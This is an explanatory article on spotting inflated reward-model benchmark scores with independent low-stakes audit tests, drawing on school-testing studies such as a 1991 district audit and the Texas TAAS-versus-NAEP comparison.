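# Detecting Inflated Reward Model Scores with Low-Stakes Audit Evaluations

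## Reward models, benchmark scores and audit tests

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to how good a response to a prompt is. Developers of language models use these scores in place of human ratings, which cost too much to collect for millions of responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method used to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses. The reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also use reward models to filter training data and to pick the best of several candidate responses.

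Developers choosing a reward model look at its scores on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with responses whose ranking is already known. A newer reward model may score higher because it judges responses better or because its developers have fitted it, knowingly or not, to the benchmark. School systems had a similar problem decades earlier, when scores rose on tests that carried rewards and penalties but rose much less on other tests of the same subjects. Education researchers responded with audit evaluations, which use a second, independent test without rewards or penalties to measure how much of the gain appears there too. Developers can check reward models in the same way.

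### Training on preference pairs

The raw material for a reward model is the preference pair, a prompt with two responses, one labelled better ("chosen") and one labelled worse ("rejected"). The labels come from human annotators or from other AI models. The usual design, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out step by step, starts from an ordinary language model and adds a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of the text into a single number, the score r. A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, then converts two scores into a probability that a judge prefers response A to response B:

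P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.82, that the annotator chooses A. If the annotator chose A, the training penalty for this pair is −ln(0.82), about 0.20. If the annotator chose B, the label's probability is 0.18 and the penalty is about 1.70. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average penalty over all pairs, which raises the scores of chosen responses relative to those of rejected ones. Lambert notes that developers commonly make one pass through the data because further passes risk overfitting, in which the model fits the particular pairs at the expense of general patterns.

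The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 0.82. A score therefore has no meaning by itself, and training does not force scores for different prompts onto a common scale.

### Accuracy, and what it samples

The standard measure of a reward model is accuracy. RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, established the usual procedure, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. The reward model scores the chosen and rejected responses separately, and the pair counts as a win if the chosen response scores higher. Accuracy is the percentage of wins, so random scores yield 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) sets one correct response against three incorrect ones for most items, which lowers the random baseline to 25%. In the two-response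 format, the size of the margin does not affect accuracy, so 2.0 against 1.9 counts the same as 2.0 against −3.0.

Accuracy therefore covers only part of what a user of reward models needs. Someone who filters a data set has to compare responses to different prompts, and accuracy doesn't measure errors in those comparisons. Adding 10 points to every score for one prompt leaves accuracy unchanged but fills the filtered data set with responses to that prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this kind of selection by keeping a fixed fraction of a pool of responses and checking the result against outside ratings. In one group of experiments, the reward model with the highest accuracy within prompts selected a lower-rated set than a model whose training matched each prompt's mean score to the average rating of its responses.

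Developers want to know whether a reward model ranks responses well across everything it will meet in use. Testing specialists call this whole range of performance a domain, and any test samples only a small part of it. Koretz (2008), in *Measuring Up*, illustrates this with a magazine publisher who wants interns with large vocabularies and tests applicants on 40 words. If the publisher replaced "feckless" with the equally hard "parsimonious", the average score would stay the same, but some applicants would score higher and others lower, which is measurement error. If someone taught every applicant the 40 words just before the test, scores would rise sharply while vocabularies hardly grew. The publisher could no longer tell who knew more words because, even though the 40 words were well chosen, knowing them would no longer indicate how many other words an applicant knew.

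RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in its four core sections. If these were a random draw from the domain and all counted equally, the standard error for a reward model with a true accuracy of 90% would be √(0.9 × 0.1 / 2,985), or 0.55 percentage points, and the model would score within about 1.1 points of 90% in 95% of such draws. On a subset of 100 pairs, the standard error would be 3 points. The real uncertainty is larger and hard to calculate, because RewardBench takes many of its pairs from existing data sets and weights some more than others.

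### Selecting on the sample

The same calculation assumes that a developer tests one reward model once. If the developer instead trains 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of exactly 90%, and publishes the best result, the published figure will be about 91% on average, because the highest of 20 independent draws lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The increase is probably smaller in practice, since versions of one model miss many of the same pairs. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers entered two identical copies of one model in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots by users' votes. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap is well within the ratings' margins of error, but a developer who may publish the better result and withdraw the other gains those 17 points without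 improving the model.

Selection can distort scores far more when each result guides the next attempt. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) analyses this problem in machine-learning competitions. When contestants fix k models before seeing any scores on a test of n items, the worst error among the k estimates grows roughly as √(log k / n). When earlier scores shape later models, that guarantee no longer applies, and the error can grow as √(k / n). For 100 submissions, ignoring constants, the second quantity is more than four times the first.

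In an extreme case, someone could fill in 1,000 answer sheets at random for RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, submit them all, and keep the roughly 500 that score above 50%. A combined sheet, made by majority vote on each pair, would score about 63%, because each kept sheet is right slightly more often than chance on these pairs and the vote adds up those advantages. On new pairs the combined sheet would score 50%, so the 13-point gain comes entirely from selecting sheets by their scores on this test.

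Developers do not work the way the worst case assumes, so it predicts ordinary practice poorly. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in the real competition they examined. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) cites a test set of 50,000 items on which researchers had reported hundreds of results. The best models still did rather well on freshly collected items. RewardBench's set of pairs is about one seventeenth that size, though, and its answers are public. The theory allows a wide range of possible inflation, and narrowing that range requires a second test.

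### What a gain contains

Score inflation is the part of a score gain that does not reflect a gain in the ability the test is meant to measure. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, developed a framework for separating meaningful from inflated gains on school tests. A much simplified version for reward models needs two lines:

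benchmark gain = real gain + test-specific gain + benchmark error

audit gain = real gain + audit error

The real gain is improvement across the domain. The test-specific gain is improvement that appears only on the benchmark, like the applicants' knowledge of the 40 words. The errors come from chance in which items were drawn for each set. Subtracting the audit gain from the benchmark gain cancels the real gain and leaves the test-specific gain plus the difference between the two errors.

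Say an older reward model scores 80% on both the benchmark and the audit, and its successor scores 92% on the benchmark and 85% on the audit.

| | Older model | Newer model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (2,985 pairs) | 80% | 92% | 12 points |
| Audit (1,000 pairs) | 80% | 85% | 5 points |

The estimated inflation is 12 − 5 = 7 points. Transfer, the share of the benchmark gain that appears on the audit, is 5/12, or 42%. Both figures are subject to error. If the four scores are treated as independent, the standard error is 0.9 points for the benchmark gain, 1.7 for the audit gain and 1.9 for the difference. A 95% interval for the inflation is about 3 to 11 points. Some inflation is very likely in this example, but its size is uncertain, mostly because the audit is small.

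The subtraction assumes that both tests sample the same domain in the same proportions. Nearly half of RewardBench's core pairs concern mathematics and code. If the newer model had improved greatly at code and the audit consisted of everyday conversation, the subtraction would count a real gain as inflation. Conversely, if the audit shares the benchmark's quirks, such as the same source of prompts or the same way of producing wrong answers, its scores will include some of the test-specific gain, and the inflation will look smaller than it is. A one-point gain must also represent the same improvement on both tests. Starting both at 80%, as in the example, ensures this only roughly, because a gain from 80% to 85% on an easy test may not represent the same improvement as it does on a hard one.

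Benchmark errors average out to zero only if developers chose the reward model without looking at its benchmark score. If they picked the highest-scoring of 20 versions, the benchmark error is positive on average. That error becomes part of the inflation, and a fresh audit would not repeat it.

### Where the stakes act

A high-stakes test brings rewards or penalties to people who can influence the scores. Koretz counts the test takers' motivation among the things that affect a score's accuracy, and this complicates audits in schools: students may not bother much with a test that does not count. A classifier reward model, the kind described above, has no such problem. It computes the same score for the same text whether the result will appear on a leaderboard or in a private notebook, so slack effort cannot explain a low audit score. (Reward models that write out a verdict before scoring are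 a less clear case, because wording that hints at a test could change what they write.)

A benchmark's stakes affect the developers whose models it scores. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report in the abstract of *Skywork-Reward* that one of their reward models holds first place on the RewardBench leaderboard, and they also used RewardBench to validate their methods. Their main method was to select training data, cutting a collection of about 378,000 preference pairs to about 80,000. Of the pairs they kept from the collection's largest component, 64% were mathematics or coding, the two subjects of RewardBench's Reasoning section. Their stated reason, which is a good one, was that these are important abilities for RLHF to improve. Such a choice can produce real gains, test-specific gains or both, and the benchmark score doesn't show which. The pressure is easier to see among chatbot developers.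 *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models.

A low-stakes test of a reward model is one whose result decides nothing its developers care about. They do not publish the result in a ranking, use it to approve a release, or let it influence their choice of data or training settings. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that a test, like a political poll, leaves out most of the domain, and that this does little harm until people have a reason to concentrate on the part it includes. The stakes depend on how developers use the test, so they can change. A set of 1,000 new pairs that starts as a low-stakes audit becomes a high-stakes benchmark if developers begin to advertise their results on it.

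A reward model's score can be inflated in four main ways. First, the training data may contain benchmark items or close copies of them (contamination), so that the model has already seen the answers. This risk is considerable for a benchmark like RewardBench, which reuses material from data sets that were already public. Second, developers may select training data or checkpoints (saved versions of a model) by benchmark score, which favours whatever the benchmark happens to contain. One team's selection can spread widely. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. Third, a reward model can learn the benchmark's format. RewardBench's 447 mathematics pairs set human-written reference answers against faulty answers from a language model, so a reward model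 that scored human-sounding text higher would get many of them right without checking any mathematics. Fourth, a developer who tests many versions and reports the best can get a score inflated by chance, even if the data and the items have no flaws.

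## The district that gave its old test again, 1986 to 1990

Through the spring of 1986, a large, poor city school district in the United States gave its third-graders a commercial multiple-choice test. The next year it switched to a competing test. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, call the old test Test C and the new one Test B because they had promised not to identify the district. In 1990 they gave Test C again, to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. By then teachers had worked with Test B for four years and had no reason to prepare students for Test C, so the old high-stakes test could serve as an audit.

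Koretz (1996), in *Using Student Assessments for Educational Accountability*, recounts that the district published every school's median score each year and that teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores. The scores were grade equivalents, which express a result as a grade and a month of the school year. A score of 3.7 is the national median for students in the seventh month of third grade, counting ten months to a school year. The district tested in spring, so for third graders 3.7 was average and 4.2 was five months ahead.

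### Mathematics on both tests

The figures below are for the median school.

| | Test C, 1986 | Test B, 1987 | Test B, 1990 | Test C, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.83 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Vocabulary | 3.8 | – | 3.6 | 3.4 |

Official mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when the district changed tests, then returned to their earlier level by 1990, with much of the rise coming in the new test's second year. On Test C, however, the median school in 1990 was four months below its 1986 result.

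Scores from the two tests in the same year aren't directly comparable because the tests used different norms, the tables that turn raw scores into grade equivalents. Publishers set these norms by testing a national sample. Test B's norms were seven years newer than Test C's and harder, so the same performance earned a lower grade equivalent on Test B. Koretz and colleagues therefore converted the 1990 Test C results to norms set within a year of Test B's. This lowered the Test C median from 3.83 to 3.7, six months below the 4.3 on Test B.

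The district had also scored 3.7 on Test B in 1987, before teachers knew the test well, and Koretz points out that the two results for unprepared students are similar. If the two publishers' scales are comparable, unprepared performance did not change over three years while the official score rose by six months, and transfer was close to zero. This is a rough estimate, since nobody gave Test C in 1987 and the two national samples may have differed. The four-month fall on Test C does not show that third-graders knew less mathematics in 1990 than in 1986. The 1986 score was probably inflated too, by years of preparation for Test C, and that inflation would have disappeared once teachers stopped preparing students for that test.

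The gap varied widely between schools. One school scored three years and three months lower on Test C than on Test B, and five of the 36 scored at least a year lower. Only five did better on Test C, by about three months at most. The extreme cases raised the average gap to nearly eight months, compared with six for the median school. Some of that difference comes from Test B's scale, which stretches high scores. The highest grade equivalent for any school was 8.4 on Test B and 5.1 on Test C.

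Koretz and colleagues checked two other possible causes. The classes that took Test C were slightly stronger than the rest of their schools, judging by their Test B results, so they lowered the school-level Test C figures to compensate. They also found that Test C scores tended to fall more in schools where minority enrolment had grown (the correlation in mathematics was −0.31), but in the typical school it had changed by less than two percentage points. Demographic change could therefore explain some of the differences between schools but not the overall fall.

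About 750 students took both tests in 1990, so comparing their scores required no adjustment for differences between groups. In mathematics, their median was at the 67th national percentile on Test B and the 51st on Test C, a gap of 16 percentile points, or seven months.

### Reading and vocabulary

In reading, the two tests nearly agreed in 1990. On the newer norms, the median school scored less than a month higher on Test C than on Test B. Students who took both tests had the same median grade equivalent on each, 3.4, and similar percentile ranks, 42 and 38. The average of the school medians was about three months higher on Test B, again because a few schools had very high scores on that test.

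The official trend suggests why reading had almost no gap. Reading scores dropped by eight months when the district introduced Test B, then rose by only one month between 1987 and 1990, while mathematics scores rose by six. If whatever produced the official gains also produced the gap, a subject with almost no gain should have almost no gap. Two subjects in one district are weak evidence of this pattern, though, and reading scores on Test C had still fallen by four months since 1986.

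Vocabulary results were in between. The median school scored about two months lower on Test C than on Test B. For individual students, the difference was also two months in grade equivalents, but it was 13 points in percentile ranks, from the 48th to the 35th. Grade equivalents correspond to percentiles differently on the two tests, so the size of a gap depends partly on the unit.

### Student effort and the parallel form

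Test C did not count for anything in 1990, so the students may not have tried as hard, and experiments show that effort can affect scores. Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Success in Education*, gave 447 American tenth-graders a 25-question mathematics test built from items in PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. Just before the test, about half of them received an envelope with 25 one-dollar bills and learned that they would lose a dollar for each question they did not answer correctly. They had no time to study, so any improvement had to come from effort during the test. The students with the envelopes answered about 1.4 to 1.6 more questions correctly, a gain of 0.20 to 0.23 standard deviations (SD, a measure of the spread of scores). The same offer made no difference to 280 students in Shanghai, who may already have been trying as hard as they could. Gneezy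 and colleagues also cite four earlier randomised studies in which rewards, or the way the test was presented, raised scores.

If low effort reduced scores by 0.2 SD, that would be a serious problem for the 1991 study. Assuming scores follow a normal curve, the drop in mathematics from the 67th to the 51st percentile is about 0.4 SD, so low effort could account for half of it. It could account for all of the smaller gaps in reading.

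Koretz and colleagues had anticipated the problem and gave another group of students a parallel form of Test B, with the same content and format but different items, a few weeks after the official test. The parallel form had no stakes either, so if students slacked off when a test did not count, their scores on it should have dropped too.

| Median percentile rank | Official Test B | Parallel form |
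|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (136 students) | 78 | 78 |
| Reading (133 students) | 57 | 55 |
| Vocabulary (136 students) | 61 | 63 |

All the differences were within two percentile points, or one month in grade equivalents. The groups were small, so the match is less exact than it looks. If scores on the two forms correlate at 0.85, which is plausible for tests of this kind, the margin of error is roughly 0.1 SD in either direction, and somewhat more because the researchers sampled whole classes. The comparison could therefore have missed a small loss of effort.

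The students had also taken Test B a few weeks earlier, and this practice may have raised their scores on a near-identical test and hidden some of the effect of lower effort. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate practice from motivation. But practice could only have hidden a loss about as large as the gain it produced. For low effort to explain the whole mathematics gap, taking Test B once would have had to raise scores on the parallel form by about 0.4 SD, which is hard to believe.

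Test B scores could still have been inflated despite the close match. A parallel form changes the particular items but keeps the original's selection of topics and its ways of asking about them, so students drilled on those features will do well on both forms. The match does show that students had not simply learned the answers to one set of questions, so any inflation from coaching must have come from features that both forms shared.

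### A matched test in new formats

Test C has a weakness as an audit because it may cover different mathematics from Test B. The researchers therefore wrote their own test. It matched the content of Test B and the district's curriculum framework but tested it in other ways, using open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions with more than one right answer.

Such questions are harder for nearly everyone, so a lower score would prove nothing by itself. The researchers therefore used equating, which places two tests on one scale. They gave both tests to students in two other districts, one with low-stakes testing and one with high-stakes testing that did not use Test B. Neither group had been preparing for either test. Suppose that students there who got 30 questions right on Test B typically got 24 right on the new test. A 24 on the new test would then count as a 30 on Test B. If students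 in the audited district scored 30 on Test B but only 20 on the new test, difficulty would explain six points of the ten-point drop, and the other four would need another explanation.

After equating, the district's students scored 15 percentile points lower on the new test than on Test B in mathematics, and seven points lower in reading. In grade equivalents, the gaps were seven months in mathematics and three in reading. (A table in the posted paper has the underlying scores in the wrong cells, but the text states these differences clearly.) None of these students had taken Test C for the study, so two separate groups taking different kinds of test showed almost the same mathematics gap, 15 and 16 points.

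Equating corrects for the difficulty of the new formats only if they are equally hard for students with the same knowledge in all the districts. Children in a poor city district may have had less experience with open-ended questions for reasons unrelated to Test B. The Test C comparison avoids this problem because both commercial tests were multiple-choice, but they may not have covered the same content. The mathematics gap is hard to dismiss because an objection would have to explain why it appeared in both comparisons. The reading result is weaker because the new test showed a moderate gap, while Test C had shown almost none.

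Lorrie Shepard, who co-wrote the study, later gave an example in *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* (Issues in Science and Technology) of how a question's format can matter. On a high-stakes test, third-graders had to circle one-third of three ice cream cones. In the district's practice materials, they had to circle one-third of three umbrellas. Shepard writes that many children who practise only this kind of question cannot circle two-thirds of nine popsicle sticks. They have learned to circle one object out of three, which is the right answer on the test and on any parallel form that uses the same format.

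### Phelps's objections

The study's most persistent critic is Richard Phelps, who has worked in test development and argues that lax security, not high stakes, inflates scores. In *The Source of Lake Wobegon* (2010), he complains that nobody can replicate a study of an unnamed district with unnamed tests, and that its findings remained a preliminary conference paper. The researchers kept the names secret because taking part was politically risky. Many districts refused for that reason, and one withdrew weeks before testing. The parallel form does not answer Phelps's objection, which still stands because outsiders cannot compare the content of Test B and Test C.

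Phelps also asks why two independently written tests should give the same result, especially four years apart. Curricula change, and one publisher may expect a topic in third grade that another places later. The parallel form doesn't resolve this objection either, since it has the same content as Test B. The researchers' own test addresses it better because they matched it to Test B and to the district's curriculum, though readers have to trust that the match was good.

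The dispute over security goes back to John Cannell, a West Virginia physician who found in the 1980s that every state was reporting elementary scores above the national average. Schools often gave these commercial tests themselves, reused the same form for years and let teachers see the questions. Phelps thinks this access explains the inflation, and that Koretz and colleagues failed to control for it.

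For this district, results on the parallel form count against much of that charge. If teachers had taught the actual questions, changed answer sheets or allowed extra time on the official test, students should have done worse on a fresh form under proper conditions. If teachers were just as careless when they gave the study's tests, that would have raised scores on Test C as well and could not explain the gap. The remaining possibility is that teachers had seen both forms of Test B and taught the questions on each. The paper gives no information about access to the second form.

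Phelps's own evidence for the security explanation is weak. He measured inflation as the amount by which a state's scores on commercial tests exceeded the national median, minus the state's advantage on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a low-stakes US test given to samples of students. Inflation averaged 10.6 points in twelve states with lax security and 8.9 in six with tight security. But in a regression on 20 states that controlled for stakes, reuse of test items and general achievement, tighter security was associated with slightly higher inflation, though the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Phelps concedes that this was a poor test of the idea, because the security a state described could be that of a different test from the one with inflated scores.

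In *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, a 2017 review of a later book by Koretz, Phelps calls motivation a "mortal threat" to this kind of study because effort on tests without stakes varies with age, sex and ethnicity. The parallel form provided a direct check on this, and its results showed no sign of a large effect among third-graders. Older children may be different. Phelps quotes a passage about motivation in which Koretz writes that the fifth-grade results were more extreme but "potentially misleading", and that only the third-grade results were presented for this reason. The check therefore has to be repeated for each age group. It matters less when researchers compare gains on two tests over time, as later studies of state results do, because low effort that stays constant on the audit lowers its first and last scores alike.

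Phelps had earlier used the parallel-form result to criticize the study, arguing that if students did equally well whether or not the test counted, the official test cannot have had real stakes. This overlooks that the district's published scores put pressure on teachers and principals, who could respond by changing what they taught, while an eight-year-old had little to gain or lose on either test. Phelps is right that the pressure was mild by later standards. Koretz wrote in *Measuring Up* that it came only from such things as "publicity and jawboning", without cash awards or threats to close schools. But if the test was not high-stakes at all, as Phelps concludes, then a published ranking was enough to produce a gap of six months or more in mathematics.

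The cause of the gap is less certain than its existence. Koretz told Education Week's *Question & Answer* (1991) that there was "only one possible explanation", instruction closely tailored to the district's test. The score comparisons are consistent with that explanation, but they do not show what teachers did in class. Phelps counters that coaching has little effect, citing a review that found gains of 0.09 SD on the verbal section and 0.16 SD on the mathematics section of the SAT, a college admission test. Those figures come from coaching older students, whereas teachers in this district had the whole school year to adapt their lessons to Test B.

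## Texas state scores against the national assessment in the 1990s

The district in the 1991 study put pressure on its schools mainly by publishing their scores. Texas attached much greater consequences to its state test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). From 1994, students in grades 3 to 8 and grade 10 took it every year in reading and mathematics. Students had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. According to the Houston Press, a school's pass rate was the main factor in its official rating, which ranged from "exemplary" to "low-performing". Within a few years of 1994, the statewide pass rate rose from 60% to 84% in mathematics and from 76% to 87% in reading.

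People called this the "Texas miracle", and it became an issue in the 2000 presidential election between the state's governor, George W. Bush, and Al Gore. Two weeks before the vote, four researchers at RAND, a non-partisan research organisation, published *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000). They compared TAAS with NAEP and concluded that the two tests showed very different amounts of improvement among Texas students.

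### NAEP as an audit

Texas wrote new TAAS questions every year and published the old ones. Each year's test resembled the last in topics, question types, wording and graphics, so coaching could still raise scores. Teachers gave the test to their own students.

Texas teachers had little reason to prepare students for NAEP because it gave no scores for individual students, schools or districts. A national panel of experts decided what it should cover, and trained administrators rather than classroom teachers gave the test. Each student answered only some of the questions for that grade, so NAEP could cover far more of a subject than a test on which every student answers every question. Klein and colleagues expected students' effort on NAEP to stay fairly constant, so effort should not distort gains.

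NAEP's main drawback was that it tested only some grades and subjects in any given year. For fourth-grade reading, the researchers could compare the two tests over the same years, 1994 to 1998. In mathematics, they had to compare NAEP gains from 1992 to 1996 with TAAS gains from 1994 to 1998.

They measured gains in standard deviations because pass rates can mislead. A pass rate changes only when students cross the pass mark, so the size of the change depends on how many students score near that mark. If scores follow a normal curve, a gain of 0.3 SD raises a pass rate of 50% to 62%, but a pass rate of 84% only to 90%. Two tests with different pass marks can therefore show different changes in pass rates even when students have gained equally on both.

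### Gains on the two tests

In fourth-grade reading, TAAS scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 SD, depending on the racial group. NAEP scores rose by 0.13 SD for white students and 0.15 SD for students of colour. White students had the smallest TAAS gain, 0.31 SD, so their transfer (the NAEP gain divided by the TAAS gain) was about 42%. For the group with the largest TAAS gain, 0.49 SD, transfer was about 31% if that group's NAEP gain matched the 0.15 SD for students of colour as a whole.

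These percentages are imprecise because NAEP tests only a sample. In recent years a state's sample has typically been about 1,750 students for each grade and subject, and about half of Texas students in the 1990s were white. With samples of that size, the standard error of white students' gain would be at least 0.05 SD, and more after accounting for the sampling of whole schools. The 95% interval for their transfer would then be roughly 10% to 70%. Chance could have affected any one comparison, but TAAS gains exceeded NAEP gains in all of them.

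Texas's best NAEP results were in fourth-grade mathematics, where scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 SD, substantially more than nationally. Texas children therefore seem to have become considerably better at mathematics, and part of the TAAS gain was probably real. TAAS gains were still much larger, especially for students of colour. The size of the difference is less certain than in reading because the TAAS and NAEP periods overlap by only two years.

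In eighth-grade mathematics, Texas's gains on NAEP were only slightly larger than the national gains, while its gains on TAAS were very large. Eighth-grade TAAS reading scores also rose, by 0.28 SD for white students, 0.37 for Hispanic students and 0.45 for black students, but NAEP's testing schedule did not allow a comparison.

Even the NAEP gains may be too high. Klein and colleagues cite evidence from Walter Haney that Texas was excluding more students with disabilities from testing while the nation was excluding fewer. More Texas students were also dropping out or repeating a grade. Such changes can raise a state's average score without anyone learning more.

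### Gaps between racial groups

Texas officials credited the testing programme with narrowing the gap between white and minority students. On TAAS, the gap between black and white students shrank substantially over four years, and by 1998 it was about half the size of the gap on NAEP. Klein and colleagues found that the NAEP gap had widened slightly. They found the same contrast for Hispanic students.

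The widening of the gap between white students and students of colour on NAEP is too small to rely on. In fourth-grade reading the gap narrowed slightly, with gains of 0.15 SD for students of colour and 0.13 SD for white students. But the NAEP results do not support the large narrowing on TAAS.

Uneven test preparation could have produced this contrast. Low-scoring schools, which typically had many poor and minority students, were under the most pressure, and Klein and colleagues cite a survey in which teachers at such schools reported more test preparation. Another possible cause is that TAAS was too easy for some students. Students who already answer nearly everything correctly cannot score much higher, so lower-scoring groups can narrow the gap in scores without narrowing the gap in achievement. But this would also have held down the average TAAS gain, so it cannot explain why TAAS scores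 rose faster than NAEP scores.

### The 20 schools

The NAEP comparison was prompted by an odd result in a smaller study. In spring 1997, about 2,000 fifth-graders at 20 urban and suburban schools in one part of Texas took TAAS. A few weeks later, the RAND researchers gave them three other tests. Two came from the Stanford 9, a commercial test series. One of these was a mathematics test on which students wrote their own answers, and the other was a multiple-choice science test. The third was a "hands-on" science test in which students carried out experiments and wrote about the results.

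The researchers then calculated the correlation between scores on each pair of tests, first across individual students and then across school averages. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Pair of tests | Across students | Across schools |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford science and hands-on science | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Stanford science and Stanford mathematics | 0.55 | 0.78 |
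| Stanford mathematics and hands-on science | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| TAAS mathematics and Stanford mathematics | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| TAAS mathematics and TAAS reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Test scores usually correlate more strongly across school averages than across individual students, because averaging largely cancels out lucky guesses and bad days. The three non-TAAS tests followed this pattern, even though they differed in subject and format. But the correlation between the TAAS and non-TAAS mathematics tests fell almost to zero across schools.

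Inflation that varies from school to school can cause this. Suppose that, without special preparation, students at three schools would average 30, 33 and 36 correct answers on TAAS. The weakest school drills its students hardest and adds six points, the middle school adds three and the strongest adds none. All three now average 36, so readers can't tell from the TAAS averages which school is stronger. But if the drilling helps everyone in a school equally, the better students in each school still outscore the weaker ones on both tests.

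The correlation across schools has little effect on the correlation across students, because most differences between students are within schools. In the RAND data, TAAS mathematics scores had a standard deviation of 13.62 points across students and 3.80 across school averages. Differences between schools made up only about 8% of the variance (3.80² / 13.62²), and the share was similar on the Stanford mathematics test. If the correlation across schools had been 0.75 instead of 0.02, the correlation across students would have risen from 0.46 to about 0.52, close to the correlations of 0.53 to 0.57 among the other tests.

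An audit should therefore compare scores at the level where people respond to pressure to raise scores. In Texas this was the school, where principals and teachers decided how much time to spend on test preparation. For reward models it is the developer, so an equivalent audit would check whether models that rank high on a benchmark also rank high on the audit. This check can detect only uneven inflation, because adding six points to every school's state score would not have changed the correlation between the two tests.

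The results for school poverty were similar. On the three non-TAAS tests, schools with more students in the subsidised lunch programme had lower averages, with correlations between −0.66 and −0.76. The correlation for TAAS mathematics was +0.13. Schools with few or many poor students did better on TAAS than those in between, which could happen if the poorest schools prepared hardest.

If the 20 schools had been a random sample, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.02 would run from about −0.43 to 0.46. Chance would rarely reduce a true correlation of 0.75 to as low as 0.02. But the researchers did not choose the schools to represent even their own region, and they wrote that they were reluctant to draw conclusions from them.

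Later work justified this caution. Toenjes (2005), in *What Do Klein et al. Tell Us About Test Scores in Texas?*, repeated the poverty analysis for 2,825 Texas schools, using the same grade, year and TAAS mathematics test. The correlation between poverty and scores was −0.55, as one would normally expect, and the poorest schools showed no unusual advantage.

In *Texas TAAS Scores Revisited*, Lorence examined how TAAS and Stanford 9 scores were related in a large urban district, using data from 258 schools across seven grades. Students took both tests in reading and mathematics within about a month of each other in spring 1999. The Stanford results had few consequences for teachers, who had seen that test only once before. Across schools, the fifth-grade correlation between TAAS and Stanford scores was 0.81 in both mathematics and reading.

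Both mathematics tests in the urban district were multiple-choice, whereas RAND had used written answers. Practice with multiple-choice questions could have raised scores on both of the district's tests and kept the correlation high. But the difference in format is unlikely to explain the gap between correlations of 0.02 and 0.81, and the near-zero correlation in the 20 schools is weak evidence about the rest of Texas.

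These replies do not settle whether the statewide gains were real. Toenjes wrote that the poverty analysis supports the validity of TAAS, but a normal correlation with poverty in one year could occur even if scores had risen too far everywhere. Lorence explicitly did not investigate the upward trend. The case for inflation across Texas rests on the comparison with NAEP, which did not depend on the 20 schools.

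### The two RAND reports

Three months before the paper on TAAS, another RAND team had praised Texas. *Improving Student Achievement* (Grissmer, Flanagan and colleagues, 2000) compared states on NAEP and found that mathematics scores were rising in most of them, at very different rates. Texas had some of the fastest gains. Bush's campaign cited this report as proof of progress, while Gore cited the later paper and called the gains "illusory". RAND's president and both research teams said the findings differed because the teams had studied different issues with different methods (Viadero, 2000, *Candidates Spar Over Test Gains in Texas*).

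Grissmer and colleagues asked why students in some states do better than similar students in others. They adjusted NAEP scores for family characteristics, which strongly predict achievement, and examined seven NAEP tests given between 1990 and 1996. Klein and colleagues asked whether gains on TAAS also appeared on NAEP. If a state's scores rose by 0.8 SD on its own test and 0.3 SD on NAEP while the national NAEP average rose by 0.15 SD, the first team would correctly find that the state had improved twice as fast as the nation, and the second would correctly find that less than half of the gain on the state's own test had transferred to NAEP.

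The two RAND teams disagreed about how unusual Texas's NAEP gains were. Klein and colleagues, who wrote the October paper, found the gains unremarkable except in fourth-grade mathematics. Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, because the July report highlighted mathematics and stopped at 1996, while the October paper included reading results from 1998. The economist Eric Hanushek, reviewing both in Education Next's *RAND versus RAND*, pointed out that only the July team had tried to adjust for students' backgrounds.

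The answer also depends on which students one compares. *Texas Gains on NAEP* (Camilli, 2000) compared fourth-graders in 1992 with eighth-graders in 1996, who were roughly the same generation of students. Mathematics scores in Texas rose by about 52 points on NAEP's scale between the two groups, the 17th-largest gain among 37 states and other jurisdictions. Most of the gains were so close together that only Guam's differed from Texas's by a statistically significant amount. Fourth-graders in 1996 could be well ahead of fourth-graders in 1992 even though students progressed at an ordinary rate from fourth to eighth grade.

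None of this changes the estimate of inflation. If the state's NAEP gains were excellent by national standards, its TAAS gains were still larger.

David Grissmer made a more relevant objection, calling it "premature" to suggest that the TAAS results were invalid. He argued that state tests are narrow by design and measure what schools teach in particular grades, while NAEP also covers knowledge outside the state's curriculum. Hanushek was likewise not surprised that scores rose faster on a test that matched the curriculum. If Texas schools taught the state's curriculum better, TAAS scores could reflect a real gain that NAEP only partly measured.

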